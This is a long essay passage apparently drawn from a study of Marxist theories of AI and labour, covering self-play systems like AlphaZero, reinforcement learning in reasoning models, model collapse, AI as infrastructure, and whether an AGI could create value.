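AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, but not in the order people learn it. After three hours of training, it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. It later found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to master "ladders", long chains of captures that human players learn about almost at once.

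AlphaZero followed within months and extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each game with almost the same settings, then had the copies play 100-game matches against the strongest available programs.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses | Training time to overtake an established program |
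|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | under 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (against the version that beat Lee Sedol) |

The training took more computation than its short duration suggests, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel. Some chess players objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match of 1,000 games, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

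These results count against the idea of a human ceiling, and also against what Pasquinelli calls a forgotten principle, that "labor has to become 'mechanical' on its own, before machinery replaces it". Nobody had made playing Go mechanical before programs learned to do it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn from game records or from self-play. DeepMind did not need Go players to break their thinking into steps, as Babbage had needed de Prony's clerks to do with calculation before he could design his engine.

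A defender of the labour view could rightly reply that Go is a human invention and a very small world. The second point matters a great deal. Because the rules of Go are complete, a computer can simulate any number of games perfectly and tell who won each one, so every game gives the program a new fact that does not depend on its own forecasts. Few kinds of paid work can be simulated and scored this way.

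Self-play also leaves gaps, because a program learns only about the kinds of positions that arise in its own games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a self-taught program that plays far above human level. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without playing Go well. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not detect as a danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used the trick without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

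A system can therefore be superhuman in ordinary play and still make mistakes that an experienced human player would not. This is a good reason not to trust a self-taught system in unfamiliar situations. But it offers little evidence of a human ceiling, since people had not found the weakness in ordinary play and needed another trained program to expose it.

### Language models and answers a computer can check

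A language model has no rulebook for the world, and most conversations have nothing like a final score. But a computer can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks in place of a game's result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cites them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

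The Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually pure case. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage in which a model studies worked solutions. The resulting system, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nobody told the model how to reason. Leaving the format reward aside, training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to its "advantage", which compares its reward *r* with those of the other attempts at the same question:

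advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write text like the correct attempts, whatever method they used.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. Its score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although the reinforcement stage included no demonstrations of this. The output was harder to read, however, because the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. The company therefore brought back thousands of examples written in a more human,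 conversational style to train the version it released as DeepSeek-R1.

Beating average contestants does not break a human ceiling, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still depended on questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need such questions, because one model sets the problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, for example, the input 5 gives the output 13. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a particular output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system then checks the answer by running the code in Python, an ordinary programming language.

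The important design choice is the reward for setting problems. It equals the share of attempts that fail, except that a problem earns nothing if every attempt fails. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it always solves earns 0. The model therefore keeps producing problems it can barely solve, which get harder as it improves.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and programming tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points, even though it had practised only on coding problems. Its new average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, although the other models had trained on thousands of problems that people had collected.

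The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and how much it improved depended on that starting point. Models with more prior training in code improved more, as did larger ones. A Llama model from Meta, which started with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points, while a rival method that used human-written mathematics problems raised the same model's score by 4.5 points.

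### Does this training add abilities or only bring them out?

Perhaps pretraining had already given these models all the ability they needed, and reinforcement learning only made it easier to find. That would fit the labour view much better, because all of the ability would then come from what people had written. The best-known evidence for this is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It shares several authors with *Absolute Zero*, which the same Tsinghua University group produced a month later.

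They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at every problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Imagine a test with two problems. The pretrained model solves the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%, for an average of 16%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one, and its average rises to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the pretrained model is almost certain to solve both, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solves only the easier one.

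Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of several sizes and families. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals overtook them when both were given more attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. The team also read samples of the reasoning to rule out lucky guesses, and mostly found valid solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but does not create new ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend what a model could solve.

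Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems teach a model least. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In their tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by half a percentage point. The share rose by 9.8 points when they first added a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems at the edge of the model's ability. In these tests, the model needed outside help to solve more problems, though only a small amount.

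Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the success rate to 70% per step brings this to about 17% (0.7⁵). The model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

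To test this, the team invented algebraic systems that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five. The trained models could then solve problems that the original models had failed in every trial. Success on whole problems followed closely from success on the separate steps. But the training made some individual skills worse while the average improved, which fits the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

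Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "able". A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Wang and colleagues treat it as unable to solve the problem, while Yue and colleagues, who sometimes allow more than 1,000 attempts, would probably treat it as able. The disagreement goes beyond wording as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain in 36% of attempts. At 30% per step, a model completes it about once in 29 billion attempts, which is too rare to be usable, whatever its pretraining contained.

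*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of the model's competence. Yue, Cai and their colleagues used fairly small models and short training runs, so their experiments are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems, though they do show that "learned by itself" is often an exaggeration.

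### A proof that no one had written

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

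Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Maier (2026) noted at the time, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the code came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

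The pretraining text cannot have contained this proof, because no one had written it. The pretrained model could have produced it in the sense that a language model gives every string of text some tiny probability, but for an argument this long that possibility means nothing. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random typing would also reach any solution eventually. Human performance is therefore not a limit for AI, even in one of the oldest and most demanding kinds of intellectual work.

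The proof is much weaker evidence that AI can do without people, because Claude had learned from mathematicians' writing and was working with a mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in a simpler setting and then in one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. We also can't tell from the result how much of Claude's skill came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. A Marxist can fairly describe the proof as the product of a great deal of past mathematical work, one living mathematician and a machine, but that past work had been available to every mathematician and had not been enough to produce a proof.

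It is uncertain how far this success will extend beyond mathematics. In a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". That covers a lot of programming and engineering, but it is less clear that it covers teaching a class or judging a novel, where people disagree about the result and may need years to see it.

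### Does model collapse show that AI needs living labour?

Pasquinelli's other evidence, from his 2025 lecture, is model collapse. People publish AI-written text, companies collect it to train new models, and the models get worse. Pasquinelli expects this to make uncontaminated human writing scarce and valuable and treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line. He compares the process to Marx's falling rate of profit and concludes that automation always depends on living labour.

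Language models can degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

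Rare things disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation learns from a sample of 1,000 words written by the last. The chance that the first sample omits the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from a sample without the word cannot bring it back. Each generation loses a little more of the original variety, and small errors build up.

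This happens because each generation's output replaces the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in the mix, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when new data is added to the old instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its first value, because each round of new errors made up a smaller part of the whole. Their experiments with language models and image generators gave the same general result. Companies have good reason to avoid the harmful case, and they can do so by keeping their old data.

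The remedy also raises a problem for Pasquinelli's conclusion. In Marx's terms, an archive of text from before 2022 is dead labour. People had to write it, but a company can keep reusing it without anyone repeating the work. Model collapse shows that a model needs information from outside itself, not that it needs a continuous supply of new human work.

The outside information need not come from people's writing. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept getting stronger. In *Absolute Zero*, a model trained on problems and answers it had produced itself. Neither system collapsed, because the rules of Go or the results of running Python code separated good results from bad ones at every step. The damage comes from recycling text without such a check. Yue and colleagues show that training can reduce the variety of a model's answers even with checks, but this is far from the breakdown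 Pasquinelli describes.

His argument is stronger for things that change. An archive from 2022 contains no later news, slang, laws or fashions, so a model that has to keep up with society needs new data, some of which has to come from people. But he also says that language models are "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came a year after the lecture, is evidence against this, because a proof in Lean fails if a single step is inconsistent.

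### What people still supply

None of these systems started from nothing. AlphaGo Zero comes closest, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they gave it. The table compares this with the other cases.

| System | Human examples it did without | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games between people | The rules and scoring of Go, its symmetries, and a network suited to a grid |
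| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked solutions in the reinforcement stage | Pretraining text, questions with known answers, and tests for code |
| *Absolute Zero* | Practice problems and their answers | Pretraining text and code, Python, the types of task, the reward formulas, and one trivial starting program |
| Claude, on the Riemann hypothesis | A proof to copy | Existing mathematics, Lean and its library of checked results, and Alpöge's guidance |

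In each case people also designed the learning method and built the computers, and for commercial chatbots people are paid to do a great deal of rating and labelling. The labour view is therefore right that AI depends on human work at the start. Language models depend on it very heavily, and the experiments on reinforcement learning suggest that much of what looks self-taught comes from the pretraining text.

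The version of the labour view in which human performance limits what machines can do is wrong. It failed for Go in 2017, and for mathematics by November 2026 at the latest. The narrower claim that machines take over a task only after people have made it mechanical also fails, at least where a computer can generate practice and check the results.

Pasquinelli's claim that AI companies will always need workers remains open. The examples here show that the kind of work they need can change. People first supplied expert moves and worked solutions, then questions and answer keys, and in *Absolute Zero* little more than a way of checking answers. Each step removed some human work from the training loop, though only in areas where answers are easy to check. Human judgement will remain an expensive part of production unless AI systems can also build reliable tests for work that has no obvious right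 answer. If they can, companies could come to depend mostly on labour already done.

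## Is AI becoming infrastructure through which capital frees itself from labour?

AI would make business as a whole less dependent on workers only if it spread through offices, shops and factories and took over work there. Training a model on fewer human examples is not enough by itself. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that this spread could happen. They expect AI to become infrastructure, like electricity, which a few companies would own and every other business would have to use. Capital could then need workers much less than it does now.

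The book came out three years before ChatGPT, and Dyer-Witheford and colleagues did not think this had already happened. They called the early, patchy adoption of AI in their time "actually-existing AI-capitalism", adapting a phrase that left-wing writers once applied to the Soviet bloc. They thought this phase might stall and collapse, as the Soviet bloc did, or lead to a much-changed capitalism or a different kind of society.

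### Minimisers and maximisers

The book reviewed in Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) argues that much of the left has misjudged AI. One camp plays down AI by pointing to the people behind it. The book's example, according to Khreiche, is Astra Taylor's 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*, which stresses how much human work supposedly automated systems still need. More recently, *From Machinery to Social Reproduction* (Hoang Minh, 2026) makes a similar argument, that AI reorganises and hides human labour instead of replacing it.

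Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but they object that the minimisers underestimate what the machines can do. Suppose people label 100 images by hand, and a program then learns to label 90 of them correctly, leaving people to fix the other ten. People would still be working behind the "automated" system, but the employer might need far fewer of them. To know whether AI replaces labour, we need to know how much work each product takes and how that is changing.

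The opposite camp, the "left accelerationists", hopes to take AI over. It includes Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason, and Aaron Bastani (*Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, 2019). They want automation to go faster so that society can detach it from capitalism and free people from wage labour, often with a universal basic income.

In DigiLabour's interview *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism* (2019), Dyer-Witheford's main objection to the accelerationists is that a basic income would leave people without power in an economy that still belonged to the owners of AI. The accelerationists hope AI will free people from capital, but it might instead allow capital to do without people. This objection is serious because workers have historically won concessions by threatening to stop work. If employers no longer needed them, a strike would cost employers nothing, and people would depend on the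 owners or the state to keep paying the basic income.

*Inhuman Power* holds that nobody can know how far AI will go, and that this ought to cause "political vertigo". The publisher's description of the book makes a much more confident claim, that AI on its current path will make humanity obsolete or turn people into permanently employed "transhumans" unless a communist revolution prevents it. The book's uncertainty is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, but it does not support such a definite forecast.

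### From railways to the "means of cognition"

Marx used the phrase "general conditions of production" for the technologies, institutions and practices that all businesses in a period rely on. A cotton mill can do without a rival's looms, but both mills need a railway to bring in cotton and carry away cloth. Electricity later played a similar role. Dyer-Witheford points out that businesses may still have to pay for these general conditions, since nineteenth-century railway owners made fortunes from what everyone else needed.

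Dyer-Witheford and colleagues call AI that has become infrastructure in this sense "means of cognition", modelled on Marx's "means of communication and transport". They took the comparison with electricity from the AI industry. In 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicted that AI would be a dull utility running behind everything, and in 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, called AI "the new electricity". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept that AI could become such a utility, but they ask who would own it.

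An invented example shows why ownership matters. Suppose law firms charge £330 to review a contract and spend £300 on wages, leaving £30 in profit. One firm starts using an AI service that costs £20 per contract and cuts its wages to £180 per contract. Its total cost falls to £200, so its profit rises to £130. Its rivals then buy the same service, and competition pushes the price down to £230, which returns every firm's profit to £30. A firm that went back to the old method would now lose £70 on each contract.

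At that point the AI company has power over the law firms. If it raises its fee from £20 to £40, they must accept less profit or charge their clients more. The firms also have more power over their employees, since they now pay £180 in wages for work that used to cost £300. The AI company's power depends on whether the firms can buy a similar service elsewhere, but employees face pressure either way.

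Earlier infrastructure such as electricity replaced muscle power. The authors think AI is different because it could supply perception and reasoning, which employers have so far had to buy as labour-power. They therefore read Marx's "general intellect" as knowledge that capital has built into machines, whereas Paolo Virno and others had located it in people's abilities to communicate and cooperate.

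However, infrastructure can spread without reducing the need for workers. Railways and electricity put some people out of work, but they also made possible whole new industries that hired large numbers of people. AI could become just as widespread and have the same effect. Showing that it will free capital from labour therefore requires showing that it will be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. In the interview, Dyer-Witheford says he thinks a general crisis of employment is possible but that it might come as a "slow tsunami", mixed up with ordinary booms and recessions.

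The theory also had to explain why companies that wanted to control AI were giving so much of it away. Google, for example, released its machine-learning software TensorFlow for free in 2015. Steinhoff's doctoral thesis describes how Google could profit from this. Google had designed its own AI chips, which at the time sped up only programs written with TensorFlow, so developers who learned the software had a reason to rent Google's computers. Outsiders also improved the software without pay, and Google could hire people who already knew how to use it.

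### Automating the people who build AI

Steinhoff's thesis *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019) tests a more hopeful Marxist theory, post-operaismo. This theory developed from *operaismo* ("workerism"), an Italian movement of the 1960s that studied how workers fought back in factories. Its best-known theorists, Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, say that work increasingly consists of "immaterial labour", which produces ideas, communication and emotional ties. In their view, people doing this work have much of what they need in their own heads, make machines part of themselves and organise their own cooperation. They argue that capital can only take a share of the result from outside, so workers become more independent of it.

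If this is true of anyone, it should be true of the people who build AI. Steinhoff interviewed engineers, data scientists and managers in the industry and found little sign of it. They used free software but did their heavy computing on machines owned by companies such as Google and Amazon. Even OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, created a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing. Microsoft then invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider.

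Their cooperation was not especially free either. Many software teams use Scrum, in which a team decides how to do its work but reports its progress at a short daily meeting. Some of Steinhoff's interviewees also used JIRA, a program that tracks each task and can be set up to take a screenshot of a worker's computer as often as every minute. Managers set the goals and watched the results, but they did not tell these specialists how to solve a problem, partly because they could not.

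The interviewees also told Steinhoff that software was taking over parts of their jobs, and several welcomed it. One programmer expected mathematics to be among the last kinds of work to be automated and was about to apply for a doctorate in it, but seven years later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The main tool was automated machine learning, or AutoML. To build a neural network, an engineer has to choose how many layers it has, how they connect and how fast it learns. No theory determines the right choices for a new problem, and one engineer called the process a "dark art". A network of only ten layers may have around ten billion possible designs, which would take almost three million years to test at ten a day. AutoML uses one learning program to propose designs for another, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. In 2019 Google entered such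 a system in a contest to predict defects in car parts, and it came second against expert data scientists.

Steinhoff calls this "automation without codification". Babbage could mechanise the clerks' arithmetic because someone had already divided it into steps. AutoML works without a written account of how a good engineer thinks, because it can search by trial and error. In DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry* (2021), Steinhoff renames the idea "synthetic automation". AutoML extends the lesson of AlphaGo from a board game to skilled, well-paid work, but it too needs a way to score results automatically. A computer can check a network's predictions against known results, while many other jobs have no comparable test.

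AutoML also shifts a company's spending from wages (*v*) to machines (*c*), as Marx described, because its search uses a great deal of computing. Employers had a strong motive to make this exchange, since AI specialists at large companies commonly earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. If the company rents its machines, part of the money that would have gone to engineers now goes to the owner of the cloud.

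Synthetic data also reduces companies' dependence on people. Companies usually get data by watching what people do, but the public and regulators increasingly object. *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (Steinhoff, 2022) examines producing data artificially instead. For example, a program can learn the statistical patterns in a set of customer records and generate records of imaginary customers, or a simulator can produce street scenes with every car already labelled. In one experiment Steinhoff cites, models trained on generated data performed about as well as models trained on the original data.

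Simulators still need people to build them. Steinhoff's later study, *Forcing generalization* (2026), looks at the "technical artists" who write procedures for generating digital objects and scenes. He classifies this as an unfamiliar kind of data work and finds it implausible that it will disappear soon, though he warns against assuming it will stay the same. This conclusion is more cautious than the one in his thesis, where he wrote that post-operaismo had mistaken labour's obsolescence for its autonomy.

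The thesis makes a good case against post-operaismo but a weaker case that capital is escaping its need for labour. Steinhoff acknowledges that he interviewed few people, none of them women or low-paid data labellers, and that he did not observe anyone at work. His own figures also show the industry hiring rapidly while it automated, with AI jobs in the United States growing 4.5 times between 2013 and 2017. A tool that does half of an engineer's tasks may lead a company to hire fewer engineers, or it may make AI projects cheap enough that the company starts more of them and hires more engineers.

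Infrastructure can also give a small group of workers unusual power. Dockers can disrupt a large part of an economy by closing a port, and Steinhoff suggests that AI engineers could do something similar if every business came to rely on their systems. Google's employees showed some of this power in 2018, when their protests led the company to drop a project analysing drone footage for the US military, though Google continued to work with the military in other areas. Steinhoff thinks this leverage may last only until companies automate the engineers' work too.

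### Big Tech and the circulation of goods

Dyer-Witheford returned to the subject with Alessandra Mularoni in *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2025). The title is their name for the largest American technology companies and the smaller firms and investors around them. The book shifts emphasis from the replacement of workers towards circulation, Marx's term for the movement of goods and money through markets. *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* (2025), a companion piece, says that these companies mainly automate selling, advertising, delivery and finance. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Amazon's warehouses move goods that other companies have made.

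In Marx's theory, workers create surplus-value in production, but the employer receives it only when the goods are sold, so selling them faster can increase the employer's yearly profit. Suppose a manufacturer has £100 to spend on wages and materials and makes a £10 profit on each batch of goods. If making and selling a batch takes six months, the manufacturer makes £20 a year. If better advertising and delivery cut this to three months, the same £100 can pay for four batches a year, and the profit rises to £40. The manufacturer will therefore be willing to pay the technology companies part of the extra £20.

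A company can become infrastructure without doing away with labour. Amazon and Uber have become hard to avoid while relying on large numbers of warehouse workers, couriers and drivers. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni describe a labour market in which companies use apps to summon people for small pieces of work and then dismiss them. In this market, capital has more control over workers and fewer obligations to them, but it still needs them.

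The circulation theory fits some companies better than others. In *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2026), Sansom objects that it blurs the difference between Apple, which sells physical products, and Meta, which clearly fits it. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni anticipate this objection by arguing that a smartphone is a device for shopping. It is, but people also use smartphones to work. Generative AI likewise has both uses, since it can help circulate goods by writing advertisements and help produce them by writing the software in a car. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni recognise that AI is now moving back into production, which brings them closer again to the argument of *Inhuman Power*.

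They also allow that generative AI may fail. Chatbots invent answers, models might collapse after training on one another's output, and investors could lose confidence, as they briefly did in August 2024. Technical failure looks much less likely in late 2026, since model collapse is avoidable and AI systems have done work they could not have done if they mostly made things up. A financial crash remains possible, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

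Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni fear "runaway dynamics" if AI succeeds. Increasingly independent systems could cause accidents, security breaches and industrial shutdowns that nobody can explain, and society might come to treat these like storms or floods. AI's role as infrastructure increases the risk, since a fault in a model that thousands of businesses share can reach all of them at once. In *A Spectre Haunts the Planet* (2025), the preface to their book, they call the idea of a world under AI's control fantastical, although they think some parts of such a world already exist.

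Their view of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is unusual among left-wing critics. They suspect that large companies support safety rules partly to limit their liability and partly because strict licences would keep out smaller rivals. But they are equally suspicious of opposition to such rules, which in practice means leaving AI to the market. Their own "biocommunist" economy, which would plan production within ecological limits, would require AI to be aligned so that it could not threaten human existence. They therefore treat the danger as real even though they distrust the companies that warn of it.

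### Who controls the infrastructure in 2026?

When *Inhuman Power* appeared, AI was far from being infrastructure. A 2017 survey of people at a conference on applied AI had found that adoption was low and that most successes were at the biggest technology companies. Steinhoff still described adoption as low in 2021. AI has since spread well beyond those companies, but widespread use is not enough to make it a general condition of production. A shop that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails would hardly notice a week-long outage, whereas a bank that uses one to handle every customer's request might have to close. The thesis depends on how many businesses rely on AI as heavily as the bank does, which the number of users doesn't measure.

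The money in AI is certainly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites figures published by Stanford University in 2026, in which the United States accounts for $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide. That is about 83% of the total and more than 23 times the amount in China, although the figures exclude government money. Sansom noted in January 2026 that seven technology companies made up almost a third of the value of the American stock market.

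*Inhuman Power* (2019) was right to expect a few companies to dominate AI, but it did not foresee which ones. It listed six leaders: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. In its view, the main advantage of all but IBM was the data they collected from their users, because better products would attract more users, whose data would improve the products further. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without a search engine or social network to supply such data. The list also omitted the chip designer Nvidia.

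The newcomers did need enormous amounts of computing power. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni observe that OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the big technology companies while taking their money. Computing power has proved a higher barrier to entry than data, which supports the part of the thesis about ownership of chips and data centres.

Downloadable Chinese models are the strongest objection to the claim that a few companies will control AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights (the numbers set by training) of powerful models. Anyone with suitable computers can run and change a copy, and the developer cannot raise the price or cut off the service. The owner of a model therefore has little power over businesses that can download one nearly as good. In the example of the law firms, an AI company that charges £40 would lose its customers if a cloud provider ran a free model for £10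 per contract.

Steinhoff's account of TensorFlow explains only part of this, because giving a model away does not guarantee control over the people who use it. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it may hope that people who try its free models will rent its machines. But a British company can run one of those models on Amazon's computers, in which case the rent goes to Amazon instead of Alibaba.

The owners of data centres are in a stronger position, because even a free model has to run on someone's chips, and training its successor takes many more. Users also depend on developers being willing to keep publishing new versions. The claim of oligopoly is therefore convincing for chips and cloud computing but doubtful for the models themselves.

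Free models help employees much less. When AI costs £10 per contract instead of £20, the law firm's total cost falls from £200 to £190, which gives it more reason to use AI in place of staff. Competition among AI suppliers protects the businesses that buy from them, but it also makes replacing workers cheaper.

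## Could an artificial general intelligence create value?

In Marx's theory, a company can gain by replacing its workers with AI, but an economy that replaced all of them would have no profit left, because profit comes from surplus-value and only human labour creates value. Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, argues that an AGI might create value too. If an AGI could fill the worker's role in the economy as well as the machine's, capitalism might continue without people.

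### Why would only human labour create value?

Marx's readers have found several reasons in his work for the claim that only human labour creates value, and these reasons lead to different answers about AGI. One reason is physical, since Marx describes labour in general as the use of human brains, nerves and muscles. But animals and engines do physical work too. In *Humans, Robots and Values*, Renaud and Cockshott (2016) point out that James Watt rated his steam engines by comparing them with horses, and that Adam Smith wrote of a farmer's "labouring cattle" as well as his "labouring servants". If effort alone created value, horses would create it. Requiring the effort to be human excludes an AGI by definition, without explaining why being human matters.

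Another possible reason why only human labour creates value is conscious purpose. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024) quotes Marx's remark that a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect builds the cell in the mind before building it in wax. Renaud and Cockshott doubt that purpose separates people from animals so sharply. Wolves divide up a hunt, with some chasing the deer and others lying in ambush, and in experiments spiders have worked out a route to their prey before setting off. They think people differ from other animals because they combine hands, language and an ability to understand what others are thinking, which lets them do almost any job. An AGI could in principle be as versatile, so a theory based on purpose cannot permanently rule out its creating value.

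The remaining reason is social. A slave has the same kind of body and mind as a wage worker, but Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that for Marx a slave produces no surplus-value. The difference is that a slave owner buys the whole person, like a horse, whereas an employer buys only a worker's labour-power. On this view, being human is not enough to create value, and it might not be necessary either if something else could occupy the wage worker's position.

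According to Cosmonaut's *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a reader's letter to the magazine, the economist Steve Keen rejects as arbitrary the assumption that machines pass on their value but never add any. Renaud and Cockshott accept that other measures of value are logically possible. For example, if producing a barrel of oil takes a third of a barrel, oil yields a surplus over what is used to produce it, just as labour does, and one could state the value of everything in barrels.

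They prefer labour because it predicts prices better. They cite studies that found a correlation above 0.95 between the labour needed for each industry's output and what that output sells for. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large industry has both more workers and more sales than a small one, whatever determines prices. They conclude that if labour governs prices because every industry needs people, it will stop doing so once industries no longer need them.

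### Kjøsen's argument

Kjøsen first set out his argument in *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?*, published in German in the journal *Maske und Kothurn* in 2018. The third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", addresses the same question.

The chapter begins with what a machine would need to be able to do to count as labouring. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the book, the authors think Marx drew too firm a line between people and other animals, and that AI is blurring the line between people and machines. If a person had made AlphaGo's most surprising moves, everyone would have called them creative and intuitive. But the authors do not count AlphaGo as labouring, because it could only play Go. They think human labour is distinctive because people can move between kinds of task and learn as they go. An AGI could do that by definition,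 and they allow that it might do so without being conscious. They therefore conclude that an AGI might labour.

In Kjøsen's account, an AGI would not automatically create value. A company that bought one would own it in the same way as a lathe or a delivery van. However clever it was, it would be fixed capital, which passes on its own cost but adds no new value. Socialist Studies reports that his earlier paper makes this case, holding that even sophisticated robots are dead labour and that a world where self-replicating robots did all the necessary work would not be capitalist.

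The chapter's "perfect machine", an extreme version of this case, is a device that copies itself from raw materials it finds around it. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Since nobody has to work to make the copies, the value of each one approaches zero. Such machines could keep making what workers need cheaper, which would keep raising relative surplus-value as long as there were still workers somewhere whose wages could fall.

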